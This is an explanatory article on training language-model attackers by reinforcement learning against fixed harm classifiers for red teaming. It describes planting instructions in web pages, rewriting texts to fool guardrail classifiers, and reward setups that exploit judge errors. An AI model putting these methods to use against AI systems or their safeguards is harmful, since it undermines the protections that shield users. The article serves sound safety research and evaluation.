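# Training red-team attackers against fixed harm classifiers, and why the learning signal runs out

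## What is an automated attacker, and what does a fixed harm classifier do for it?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. With generative AI, red teamers write inputs meant to draw out behaviour the developer wants to prevent. One common attack is the jailbreak, a request worded so that a model helps with something it would normally refuse. Another is the prompt injection, an instruction planted in material the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email, that diverts the model from what its user asked for. Some red teaming only aims to show that a failure exists, which takes one good example. Red teaming is also increasingly used to produce numbers, above all the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these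 numbers often cannot support the comparisons people draw from them.

People still do much of this work by hand, but *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used red-teaming benchmark, points out that manual testing cannot cover the range of situations a model will meet. The shortage of attacks also hurts training. According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), collections of known attacks are so small that a model trained to resist them soon learns their particular patterns and remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

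Prompting an existing language model to write the attacks solves the problem of quantity. But Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that prompted attackers produce varied attempts that seldom work, because they get no reward signal to learn from. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) succeed more often, but they tend to repeat nearly the same successful attack.

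The gain from training can be large. OpenAI built an attacker called GPT-Red by training its GPT-5.5 model further, and Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest. GPT-5.5 without this training did about as well as the human contestants when given a single try, and better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red did better still. On ten further tasks that involved stealing simulated data, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept finding attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also mentions that a trained attacker found strategies the company's human testers had not. Both accounts come from the company that built the attackers. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack GPT-Red would not try, so trained attackers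 look more like an addition to human red teamers than a replacement.

### One round of training

The usual setup has three models. The attacker is the language model being trained. The target, which many papers call the defender or the victim, is the AI system that the attacker tries to make fail. The harm classifier reads a text and scores how likely it is to be harmful.

In a harmless example from Beutel and colleagues, the attacker tries to get an assistant to urge daily exercise on a user who never asked about it. One round might go like this.

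1. The attacker writes a passage and plants it in a web page that the assistant has to summarise.
2. The target reads the page and writes its summary.
3. The classifier reads the summary together with the question "Does this text urge daily exercise?" and gives a probability for "yes".
4. That probability becomes the reward, the number that training tries to increase.

Suppose the attacker makes four attempts. Three lead to ordinary summaries, which score 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The fourth leads to a summary that closes with advice to take a brisk walk every morning, and it scores 0.85. Training then makes the attacker write passages like the fourth more often, and the loop repeats. Perez, Huang and colleagues ran this loop with a classifier for offensive replies in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Beutel and colleagues score unsafe content by averaging the answer to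 a question about the specific goal with the verdict of a general moderation model.

The attacker can't tell from the reward why the fourth passage worked. Some developers give it more information. OpenAI, for example, lets its attacker try a draft on a simulated target and read the target's reasoning before submitting a final version. The attacker's training still depends on the final version's score.

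### The classifier as judge and as opponent

In the exercise example, the classifier acts only as a judge. The attacker tries to change the target's response, and the classifier determines whether it succeeded. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) uses this arrangement. A 14-billion-parameter attacker writes jailbreaks, a smaller model, Phi-4-mini, answers them, and the HarmBench classifier decides whether each answer counts as a success. When the attacker gets no reward, it is usually because Phi-4-mini refused.

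The classifier can also be the target. Many chatbots sit behind a guardrail, a small classifier that screens messages and blocks the harmful ones, and a developer may want to find the texts it gets wrong. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) train an attacker to do this, with no chatbot involved. The attacker starts with a text correctly labelled safe or unsafe and rewrites it in a chosen language so that the label should still hold. Its reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so the attacker does poorly when the classifier is right. Suppose the text is a safe question about how to kill a frozen computer program. If the classifier gives the rewritten question a 95% chance of being safe, the reward is about 0.05. If the word "kill" misleads the classifier into giving it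 only a 10% chance, the reward is about 2.3.

A long run of failed attempts can therefore have different causes. If the classifier is a judge, the target most likely resisted the attacks, though the record would look the same if the judge had missed harmful replies. If the classifier is the opponent, it labelled the texts correctly. Making a judge more accurate improves the reward but doesn't necessarily make winning harder, whereas making an opponent more accurate leaves the attacker fewer mistakes to find. Wallace and colleagues make the same distinction when they place the work of Deng and colleagues among the closest to their own but note that its defender is only a classifier.

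Training an attacker also requires a way to tell when the classifier is wrong. The classifier's own output can't show this, so Deng and colleagues compare it with the label on the original text. That works as long as the rewriting preserves the meaning. If the rewriting makes an unsafe text harmless, a classifier that calls it safe is correct, but the attacker is still rewarded, which is called a false win.

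Real products can use a safety classifier to filter replies. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) studies systems that show a reply only if such a classifier passes it. An attacker must get past both the target and the filter, and a second classifier must judge the replies that get through. Using one classifier for both jobs would be a mistake, because with the same threshold every reply that reached the user would count as safe and the attacker could never win.

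### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier of this kind usually produces a score, then converts it into a verdict. In an example from Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a model gives an email a 0.75 chance of being spam, and the developer picks a threshold above which emails go to the spam folder. OpenAI's free moderation model returns both an overall yes-or-no flag and a separate score for each category of harm, according to *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026).

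A classifier makes a false positive when it flags a harmless text, and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, warns that even a refusal can be flagged, which is a false positive. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones, as Perez and colleagues note, so the best threshold depends on which error does more damage. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes weighing these errors when choosing a judge, using 100 prompts and replies of which about half were jailbreaks. Three of the open judges agreed with the reference labels about 80% of the time, but one of them had a false-positive rate of 23%. Another candidate missed 74% of the jailbreaks. Llama Guard was chosen for its low false-positive rate and because anyone can rerun it.

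Judges in current use still err often enough to matter. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the HarmBench judge matched human labels on 82% of replies in one comparison and 90% in another, and it was the most accurate judge or close to it both times. Chouldechova and colleagues work out what such errors do to a success rate. Let α be the true share of successful attacks, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate that a study can expect to measure is

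TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rate is 60% on the system where the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, and 46% on the other, where they are 0.76 and 0.16. Two equally safe systems therefore appear to differ by 14 percentage points. The formula also implies that when no attack really works, the true success rate α is zero and the measured rate equals the FPR, so every reward the attacker gets in training is a false positive.

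The classifier can give the attacker either a graded score or a binary verdict. Tava uses a verdict, with 1 for success and 0 for anything else. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses a graded score. A language model marks each reply from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the attacker's aim (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d), and the reward is a × (c + d) / 200. A reply with marks of 8, 3 and 4 gets 0.28, while a reply that misses the aim altogether gets 0, however harmful it is. A binary verdict would probably give both replies 0, so the reward wouldn't show that the first came closer.

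A grader still needs a definition of success, and definitions differ. Mazeika and colleagues count a reply as a success if the target clearly tried to do what the attacker wanted, even if the code it wrote would not run, because they want to test a model's safeguards and not its skill. *MT-JailBench* (2026) rescored published multi-message attacks, counting a success only when three judges agreed. Success rates fell most for methods that had relied on lenient yes-or-no judges.

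### What stays fixed, and why

A fixed, or "frozen", model does not change while the attacker trains. Developers can fix the classifier, the target or both. When the target is the classifier itself, there is only one model to fix.

| Study | Under attack | What decides success | What training updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beutel and colleagues | a language model | a language model that answers a yes-or-no question, sometimes with a moderation model | the attacker |
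| Tava | Phi-4-mini | the HarmBench classifier | the attacker and the target |
| Wallace and colleagues | a varied group of language models | programmed checks and scoring rubrics | the attacker and the targets |
| Deng and colleagues | a guardrail classifier | the label of the original text | the attacker and the classifier |

The most obvious reason to keep the classifier fixed is that updating it takes more work. Each of Tava's three runs generated 36,864 attacks for training, and the reply to each needed a verdict. A fixed classifier only has to run on those replies. Updating it would also require correct labels for the attacker's newest texts, and people would have to write those labels unless each text inherits one, as in Deng and colleagues' work.

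A fixed classifier also keeps rewards consistent. If the classifier changes during training, the same reply may earn a high reward at one point and a low one later. A target that keeps learning has a similar effect. One controlled experiment used the method behind GPT-Red to train a different attacker against a smaller GPT-5 model. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the target learned to resist its current strategy. Wallace and colleagues interpret this as a sign of healthy training, and they may well be right, but a falling rate on its own could equally mean that the attacker is getting worse. Tava avoids this ambiguity by training attackers against a target that learns and measuring them against a frozen copy. Over a whole run, the attackers succeeded in only 17% to 34% of attempts against the current version of the target. Against the frozen copy, their success rates ended 58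 to 81 percentage points above those of the untrained attacker.

Fixed parts also let researchers compare results across studies. Mazeika and colleagues trained an open classifier for HarmBench partly because a company can change a closed model without notice or withdraw it within a year. They also warn against reporting results on the same classifier that the attacker trained on, since the attacker may have learned that classifier's quirks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) likewise measures success differently at test time than in training. *TriPlay-RL* (2026), however, argues that static, generic criteria often steered earlier attackers away from the real weaknesses of the model they were attacking.

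A fixed classifier can score every attempt by the same standard and with little compute, but it can't ensure that the scores differ, and the attacker learns only from differences. If all four summaries in the exercise example had scored 0.02, or all four had scored 0.85, no passage would have stood out for training to reinforce. Tava had the attacker write sixteen attacks for each harmful request and compared them only with one another. Early in training, when about 4% of attacks succeeded, 39% of these groups contained both a success and a failure. The attacker learned nothing from the other 61%, because all sixteen verdicts in each group were identical.

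## How does a classifier's score change the attacker?

The classifier returns one number. Training uses this number to adjust each of the attacker's billions of parameters, the internal values that determine what it writes, up or down. The usual method is the policy gradient, which makes the texts the attacker has just written more or less likely according to how well they scored. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that acts, here the attacker.) *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives this family of methods from a single formula.

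### From a score to a direction

A language model gives every possible text some probability and then draws one. Let p(x) be the probability that the attacker writes the text x, and R(x) the reward that x earns. The target may reply differently each time it reads x, so R(x) is an average over its replies. Training tries to increase the expected reward J, which weights each text's reward by the text's probability:

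J = Σ p(x) × R(x)

The sum covers every text that the attacker could write. Now pick one of the attacker's parameters and call it θ. A small change in θ makes some texts likelier and others less likely, but it leaves R(x) alone, because the target and the classifier have their own parameters. The slope of J is therefore

dJ/dθ = Σ R(x) × dp(x)/dθ

If the slope is positive, training should raise θ, and if it is negative, training should lower it. The trouble is that nobody can add up a sum over all possible texts. Sampling would give a good estimate if each term carried its probability p(x) as a weight, since the average over many sampled texts would then approach the true sum. The terms above don't carry that weight, but a rule of calculus supplies it. The slope of log p(x) equals the slope of p(x) divided by p(x), so dp(x)/dθ can be replaced with p(x) × d log p(x)/dθ:

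dJ/dθ = Σ p(x) × R(x) × d log p(x)/dθ

This is the average of R(x) × d log p(x)/dθ over the texts that the attacker writes. Training can estimate it by having the attacker write some texts, scoring them and averaging this product over them. Shen and colleagues trace this estimator, called REINFORCE, to a 1992 paper by Williams. The remaining slope, d log p(x)/dθ, depends only on the attacker. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability, and log p(x) is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities.

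The rewritten formula gives the correct slope in the exercise example. Suppose the attacker can write only two passages. Passage A leads to an ordinary summary and scores 0.02, while passage B gets the exercise advice into the summary and scores 0.61. The attacker currently writes A with probability p = 0.75, and p is its only parameter. The expected reward is 0.02p + 0.61(1 − p), so its true slope is 0.02 − 0.61 = −0.59, and training should lower p. The formula's estimate is 0.02 / 0.75 ≈ 0.03 when the attacker writes A and −0.61 / 0.25 = −2.44 when it writes B. Since the attacker writes A with probability 0.75, the expected estimate is −0.59, which matches the true slope.

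### Why the classifier can stay closed

In the last formula, R(x) is just a number that multiplies another term. The formula doesn't include the slope of R(x), so training doesn't require knowing how the score would change if the text changed slightly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that the policy gradient only requires running the model and observing the rewards. The target's behaviour drops out of the formula for the same reason.

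This matters because many judges have no useful slope. Perez and colleagues wanted a method that would work with any target and any test for harm, so they did not assume that either was differentiable (meaning that such slopes can be computed) or open to inspection. One of their example judges is a few lines of Python that check the reply for a social security number. A company's closed model that returns only a score would also work.

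*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that makes this separation complete. The system trains attackers against the guardrails of financial-services chatbots. Some of its judges are language models, one looks for text that matches a reference collection, and another only checks whether the chatbot refused. The program that updates the attacker never contacts the target or the judge. It receives only a batch of finished attacks and their scores, so the team can replace a judge without changing the training code.

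Learning from the score alone takes many attempts, because the score only ranks a text against others, while a gradient through the classifier could indicate which parts of the text to change. The formula also uses the score whether or not it is right, so a false positive pushes the attacker as strongly as a real success with the same score.

### The baseline and the advantage

Scores between 0 and 1 are never negative, so every text the attacker writes gets some encouragement, including the failures. In the two-passage example, every draw of A gave 0.03, which wrongly pushed the attacker towards writing A more often. The rarer draws of B corrected this on average, but a short run of attempts might contain no B.

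The remedy is to subtract a number b, the baseline, from every reward. This leaves the average slope unchanged, for a simple reason. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1 whatever the value of θ, so when θ changes, the gains and losses in probability cancel out:

Σ p(x) × d log p(x)/dθ = Σ dp(x)/dθ = 0

Subtracting b from every reward therefore subtracts b × 0 from the slope. This holds for any b that doesn't depend on which text the attacker drew.

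A natural choice for b is the attacker's average reward, which is about 0.17 in the example. A draw of A now gives (0.02 − 0.17) / 0.75 = −0.20, and a draw of B gives −(0.61 − 0.17) / 0.25 = −1.76. The average is still −0.59, but both draws now push p down. The estimates also vary less from draw to draw, with a standard deviation of about 0.68, down from 1.07.

R(x) − b is called the advantage. It is positive when an attempt scored higher than the attacker usually does on that task and negative when it scored lower. From here on, the update uses the advantage instead of the raw score.

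### Comparing attempts within a group

The average reward isn't known in advance, so training has to estimate it. The older approach trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward before the text is finished. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, the critic is typically about as large as the model it assists. It is also hard to train, because usually only the last token receives a score.

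*DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and their average score serves as the baseline. Suppose that four attempts at the exercise task score 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.61. The mean is 0.68 / 4 = 0.17, and the advantages are

−0.15, −0.14, −0.15 and +0.44.

The update makes the fourth passage more likely and the other three less likely. Because the same parameters produce every text, passages that resemble the fourth also tend to become more likely, which is how the update can improve texts the attacker hasn't written yet.

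The group average includes the attempt's own score, so it is not quite the baseline that the proof above requires, but the only effect is to make the steps a little smaller. Comparing the fourth attempt with the average of the other three gives 0.61 − 0.023 = 0.587, which is 4/3 of 0.44, and the same factor applies to each of the other attempts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the general proof.

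The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which turns the four numbers into −0.59, −0.55, −0.59 and +1.73. The division puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale, but it can also inflate trivial differences. If the fourth attempt had failed too and scored 0.02, the second attempt would have been the best, at 0.03, and its advantage would also have been +1.73. A difference of 0.01, which may be only noise in the judge's scores, would count as much as the real success did. The same survey warns that very easy and very hard tasks produce unstable updates in this way, and describes a variant that omits the division. Liu and colleagues keep it but add a constant to the standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages in groups whose scores hardly differ.

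GRPO normally gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If one sentence of the fourth passage was solely responsible for its score, training still reinforces the rest of the passage, and only further attempts can separate that sentence's effect from the rest. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reduces this problem for attacks that run over several messages by scoring the target's reply to each one, so a refused message gets almost no reward even if a later one succeeds. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that comparing attempts only with others at the same task also requires many attempts per task.

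GRPO has become a common way to train attackers. *Learning to Attack and Defend* uses it and cites six earlier studies that did too, three on prompt injection and three on jailbreaks. Its use is less settled when the target learns at the same time. An earlier project found GRPO unstable in that setting and chose another method, but *Learning to Attack and Defend* got it to work by first training the attacker alone and then updating the attacker and target in turn.

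### The KL penalty

Nothing described so far keeps the attacker's texts varied, or even readable. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the text with the best score. This would be true even with a perfect classifier and a perfect search through all possible texts. An attacker that maximizes expected reward is therefore close to useless to a developer who wants to find many different failures.

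Most attackers therefore train with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If p₀(x) is the probability that the starting model gave to a text, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p(x) / p₀(x)) over the texts that the attacker now writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the attacker comes to favour texts that the starting model rarely wrote. Training then tries to increase

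J − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO subtracts the penalty separately, as in this formula, while older methods usually built it into the reward for each token.

Korbak and colleagues also give the exact solution of the new problem. The ideal attacker writes each text with a probability proportional to

p₀(x) × exp(R(x) / β).

The ideal attacker is the starting model with its preferences reweighted by the score. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write two passages, one scoring 0.02 and the other 0.61. With β = 1, the ideal attacker writes the higher-scoring one 1.8 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, it does so about 365 times as often. Weakening the penalty therefore makes the attacker more successful but less varied.

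Under this formula, even ideal training can leave the attacker writing a failing passage more often than a successful one. Suppose that one passage always fails and scores 0, another always succeeds and scores 1, and the starting model was a million times likelier to write the first. With β = 0.1, training raises the odds of the second passage relative to the first by a factor of about 22,000, so the attacker would still write the failing passage about 45 times as often as the successful one. The penalty therefore keeps the attacker away from gibberish, but also from any strategy that the starting model was very unlikely to use.

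Weakening the penalty loosens this restriction but can also reduce variety. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studied judges that return only yes or no, with mathematical reasoning and similar tasks in mind. Without a penalty, a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that gives every correct answer in turn. A very small penalty should in theory break the tie in favour of variety, because the ideal solution is then the starting model restricted to its correct answers. However, real models can rarely reach that solution and only approximate it.

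Dymetman's toy example has five possible answers, three of them correct. One model is right 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers much as the starting model did. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak enough, the second model scores higher, because the extra five points of accuracy outweigh the lost variety. The same reasoning should apply to an attacker with a yes-or-no judge. Some recent work on reasoning models drops the penalty. *Learning to Attack and Defend* keeps it, and its attackers still tended to lose diversity.

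### The founding case

Perez and colleagues at DeepMind trained their attacker two years before GRPO existed, but their experiment contains almost everything described above. The target was a chatbot made by prompting Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to be respectful and polite. The attacker was a second copy of Gopher. The judge was a version of Gopher with 1.4 billion parameters, which the team had trained to recognise offensive replies using conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots. It agreed with the human labels about 85% of the time.

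The team tried four ways of producing questions, each building on earlier results.

1. In the zero-shot method, the attacker received only the opening of a list of questions to ask someone and continued it. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%.
2. In the few-shot method, the prompt also contained earlier questions, chosen mostly from those that had worked.
3. In supervised learning, the team trained the attacker to imitate the zero-shot questions that had worked.
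4. In reinforcement learning, the attacker started from the supervised model, a so-called warm start, and trained on the judge's scores. A critic supplied the baseline, and a KL penalty held the attacker near the supervised model.

The reward was −log(1 − r), where r is the judge's probability that a reply is offensive. For small values of r, the reward is almost equal to r, so a reply with r = 0.02 earned about 0.02. It rises steeply as r approaches 1, reaching 2.3 at r = 0.9 and 4.6 at r = 0.99, which gave the attacker a strong incentive to turn a probable success into a near-certain one. Using log r would instead magnify the differences among failures. An output without a question mark earned −3, which kept the attacker asking questions.

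The team trained with three strengths of the KL penalty. They also counted how many of the three-word sequences in each set of questions were unique, as one measure of variety.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
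| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, middle penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

With the weakest penalty, the attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, over eleven times the zero-shot rate. But 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible". It mostly asked the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, and the chatbot tended to give answers such as spying on people. Questions of this kind already appeared among the zero-shot successes, so training had turned something the untrained model sometimes produced into the attacker's main attack. This is to be expected from a method that reinforces its own samples.

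The 42% therefore measures how reliably the attacker could exploit a weakness, and gives little idea of how many weaknesses the chatbot had. Perez and colleagues describe the methods as trading variety against success, and their figures support that. The benefit of reinforcement learning is less clear at the strongest penalty, where variety survived. A much smaller attacker, with 7 billion parameters and only examples in its prompt to learn from, reached 13.4% with more varied questions. However, 36% of those questions were themselves offensive.

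The same classifier provided the rewards and measured the results, so part of the gain may not be real. Mazeika and colleagues later warned against this practice. When the team used the classifier to rate the attacker's questions, it flagged far too many, because in its training data the person doing the provoking always spoke first. Putting "Hello" before each question cut the number of flags by a factor of 3.5. This error affected the ratings of the questions rather than the rewards, but it shows that a classifier can respond to a feature unrelated to harm.

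Later work has used the same basic loop at a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, and they call this the largest documented training run for language-model safety.

### What the method needs

Whether the baseline comes from a critic or from a group, some attempts must score better than others for the attacker to learn from the scores. When a group's scores are all equal, every advantage is zero, and dividing by the standard deviation, which is also zero, gives an undefined result. *Learning to Attack and Defend* sets the advantage to zero in such cases, and Liu and colleagues leave out groups whose scores are nearly identical. In the original GRPO formula, the KL penalty would still apply to such a group, but it could only pull the attacker back towards its starting model.

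Uniformly high scores are no use for training either. *CHASE* (2026), which trains both an attacker and a defender, leaves harmless requests out of the defender's training because the model already answers them well, so they earn about 0.8 each time and provide almost no signal. An attacker facing a very weak target would have the same problem, so Wallace and colleagues expect future attackers to learn more from OpenAI's more robust models than they can from the current ones. Perez and colleagues' target was neither too strong nor too weak. Before any training, about one question in 27 drew an offensive reply, so there were successes to reinforce and plenty of failures to compare them with.

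## Why does learning stop when almost every attack fails?

Perez and colleagues' untrained attacker already had some successes to learn from, but a more robust target might fail only once in ten thousand attempts. The slope that training follows then becomes very small, and most batches of attempts contain no successes, so they give an estimate of exactly zero for that slope. The small slope is a separate problem from the zero estimates, because it can stall an attacker even when it is estimated perfectly.

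### A very small slope

Suppose the judge gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The expected reward J is then the success rate, s. Failures drop out of the policy-gradient formula because their reward is zero, which leaves

ds/dθ = s × A

where A is the average of d log p(x)/dθ over the successful attempts. Let B be the same average over the failed ones. The average over all attempts is zero, for the reason that made it safe to subtract a baseline:

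s × A + (1 − s) × B = 0

Multiplying this line by s and subtracting it from the one before gives

ds/dθ = s(1 − s) × (A − B)

The difference A − B gives the direction of the change, towards texts that succeeded and away from texts that failed. The factor s(1 − s) is the variance of the reward, the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean. It is 0.25 when half the attempts succeed, about 0.01 when one in a hundred does, and about 0.0001 when one in ten thousand does. It also shrinks as s approaches 1, but by then the attacker has little room to improve.

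The formula alone doesn't prove that the slope shrinks, because A − B could grow to compensate, as it did in the earlier example with two passages. The parameter there was the probability itself, and the slope was −0.59 at every value of the parameter. A language model's parameters instead produce a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Raising one token's score by a small amount can't raise the logarithm of its probability by more than that amount, which limits how large A − B can become. If a model chooses between one successful text and one failing text, and θ is the difference between their scores, A − B is always 1 and the slope is s(1 − s).

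### A group with no success

In practice, training has to estimate the slope from a limited number of attempts at each task. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, which trains attackers on a series of increasingly robust targets, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. If each of K attempts succeeds with probability s, the chance of an informative group is

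1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

The two subtracted terms are the chance that all K attempts fail and the chance that all K succeed. For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate s | Reward variance s(1 − s) | Chance that a group is informative | Average number of groups per informative one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 57% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.8% | 125 |
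| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.08% | 1,250 |

Larger groups help little when the total number of attempts is fixed. At a success rate of 1%, doubling the group size from eight to sixteen raises the chance that a group contains at least one success from 7.7% to 14.9%. But each group also uses twice as many attempts, so the attacker gets about as many informative groups as before.

Training has a cold start when the untrained attacker never succeeds, so that no group is informative. A cold start is hard to distinguish from bad luck. If one attack in ten thousand succeeds, there is still a 45% chance that a thousand groups of eight contain no success. The record would look the same if the target were unbreakable or the scoring code were broken. In *What Broke & Why*, a field guide to failed training runs, Verma (2026) therefore advises anyone whose reward stays at zero to check the code that extracts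 the answer for scoring, as well as the variance within groups.

False positives can also make groups look informative. If every attack fails but the judge wrongly marks 1% of them as successes, 7.7% of groups will seem to contain both a success and a failure.

Success rates usually differ from task to task, which further reduces the share of informative groups. When about 4% of Tava's early attacks succeeded, the formula would have made 48% of the groups of sixteen informative if every request had been equally hard. Only 39% were, probably because the successes were concentrated on the easier requests and many others had almost none.

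Mathematics training shows the same pattern on a much larger scale. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used 215,608 problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had attempted 64 times each. By the formula, on average, 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of eight attempts. With groups of 64, the figure is still 17%. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%.

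Bay and Yearick call 11.2% of the problems silent at every group size, because the model solved them either every time or never. That claim is too strong for the problems the model never solved, some of which would probably be solved with more attempts. A problem with a true success rate of 1% would go unsolved in 64 attempts more than half the time.

Whether a task gives a signal also depends on the model and the stage of training. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) trained two search agents on the same pool of questions. By the end, nearly half the questions had become too easy for the 4-billion-parameter agent, while the 1.7-billion-parameter agent still had more questions that were too hard than too easy. The training program set aside questions on which every attempt earned the same reward and retried them later,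 and many then gave a signal. About 40% of these had earlier been too easy, so the agent had started to fail some questions it used to answer every time.

Tasks with success rates of 5% and 95% have the same variance, but the 5% task is likely to become more informative as the model improves, while the model will soon have nothing more to learn from the 95% task. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) therefore keeps more hard tasks than easy ones. *EchoRL* describes how tasks become too easy during training, with every attempt succeeding in a growing share of groups until the gradient vanishes and performance stops rising.

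### What dividing by the standard deviation can and cannot do

GRPO's division by the standard deviation might look like a cure for small differences. Bay and Yearick derive its exact effect for yes-or-no rewards. If k of K attempts succeed, the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(K − k)) / K

Without dividing by σ, the group's update is σ² × (A − B), where A and B are now averages over the successes and failures in this group. Dividing by σ makes it σ × (A − B). Since σ is never more than 0.5, the division always enlarges the update, by the largest factor when nearly all the group's attacks fail or nearly all succeed.

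| Successes in a group of eight | Size of the update without division | Size with division |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined, set to 0 |

A lone success therefore counts three times as much as it would without the division, while an even split counts only twice as much. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 tasks of varying difficulty, each with its own parameter, to see whether this matters over a whole run. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. A language model shares its parameters across tasks, so the benefit could be larger or smaller. The division also triples the effect of a lone false positive.

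The division doesn't help a group with no successes, because there is no difference in reward to enlarge. It also doesn't make up for successes being rare. With groups of eight and a success rate of one in ten thousand, the average update is still about 1,750 times smaller than at a 50% success rate, for the same A − B.

*ExTra* (2026) proves that a group with equal rewards can change the model only through the KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect in practice. In one experiment, a small model trained only on 190 mathematics problems that it had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates.

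Some researchers think a model can still learn from groups with equal rewards. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, replace the missing advantage with one based on how uncertain the model was about each token. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) later added this method to a GRPO setup for two small models, and scores rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Such a small gain is unsurprising, because the model's uncertainty doesn't show which failed attempt came closest to working. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes a very large training effort that instead tried to produce more groups with mixed rewards. Wider exploration cut the share of groups with equal rewards by 17%, but after further measures about 5% of all groups still had equal rewards.

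Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) ran a harder test in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*. They used four methods to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a star-shaped graph. Three of the methods had features that should help when rewards are scarce, such as credit for individual steps or an incentive to vary the answers. All four methods worked on a small graph, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, but failed on a larger one, where it never succeeded.

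One method failed because it credits a step for raising the chance of eventual success, and that chance stays at zero when no continuation ever succeeds. Another method can measure progress with a different, more capable model. This gave credit to 50% to 60% of the steps, but the trained model still solved nothing and often began repeating itself. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the capable model's way of working was too different from that of the model in training. A non-zero signal therefore helps only if it rewards steps the model can learn to take.

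### Graded scores and the limit on learning

Most of this reasoning assumes a yes-or-no judge. With a graded score, two failed attacks rarely earn exactly the same reward, so there is nearly always a difference to learn from. Liu and colleagues, whose judges mostly return graded scores, treat a group as uninformative only when the standard deviation of its rewards is below 0.001. But Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that tiny differences in score still produce a tiny slope.

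Their theorem concerns one task and the texts that the model might write for it. Let STD be the standard deviation of the reward over those texts, weighted by their probabilities. For rewards between −1 and 1, the theorem says that

size of the gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × STD^(2/3)

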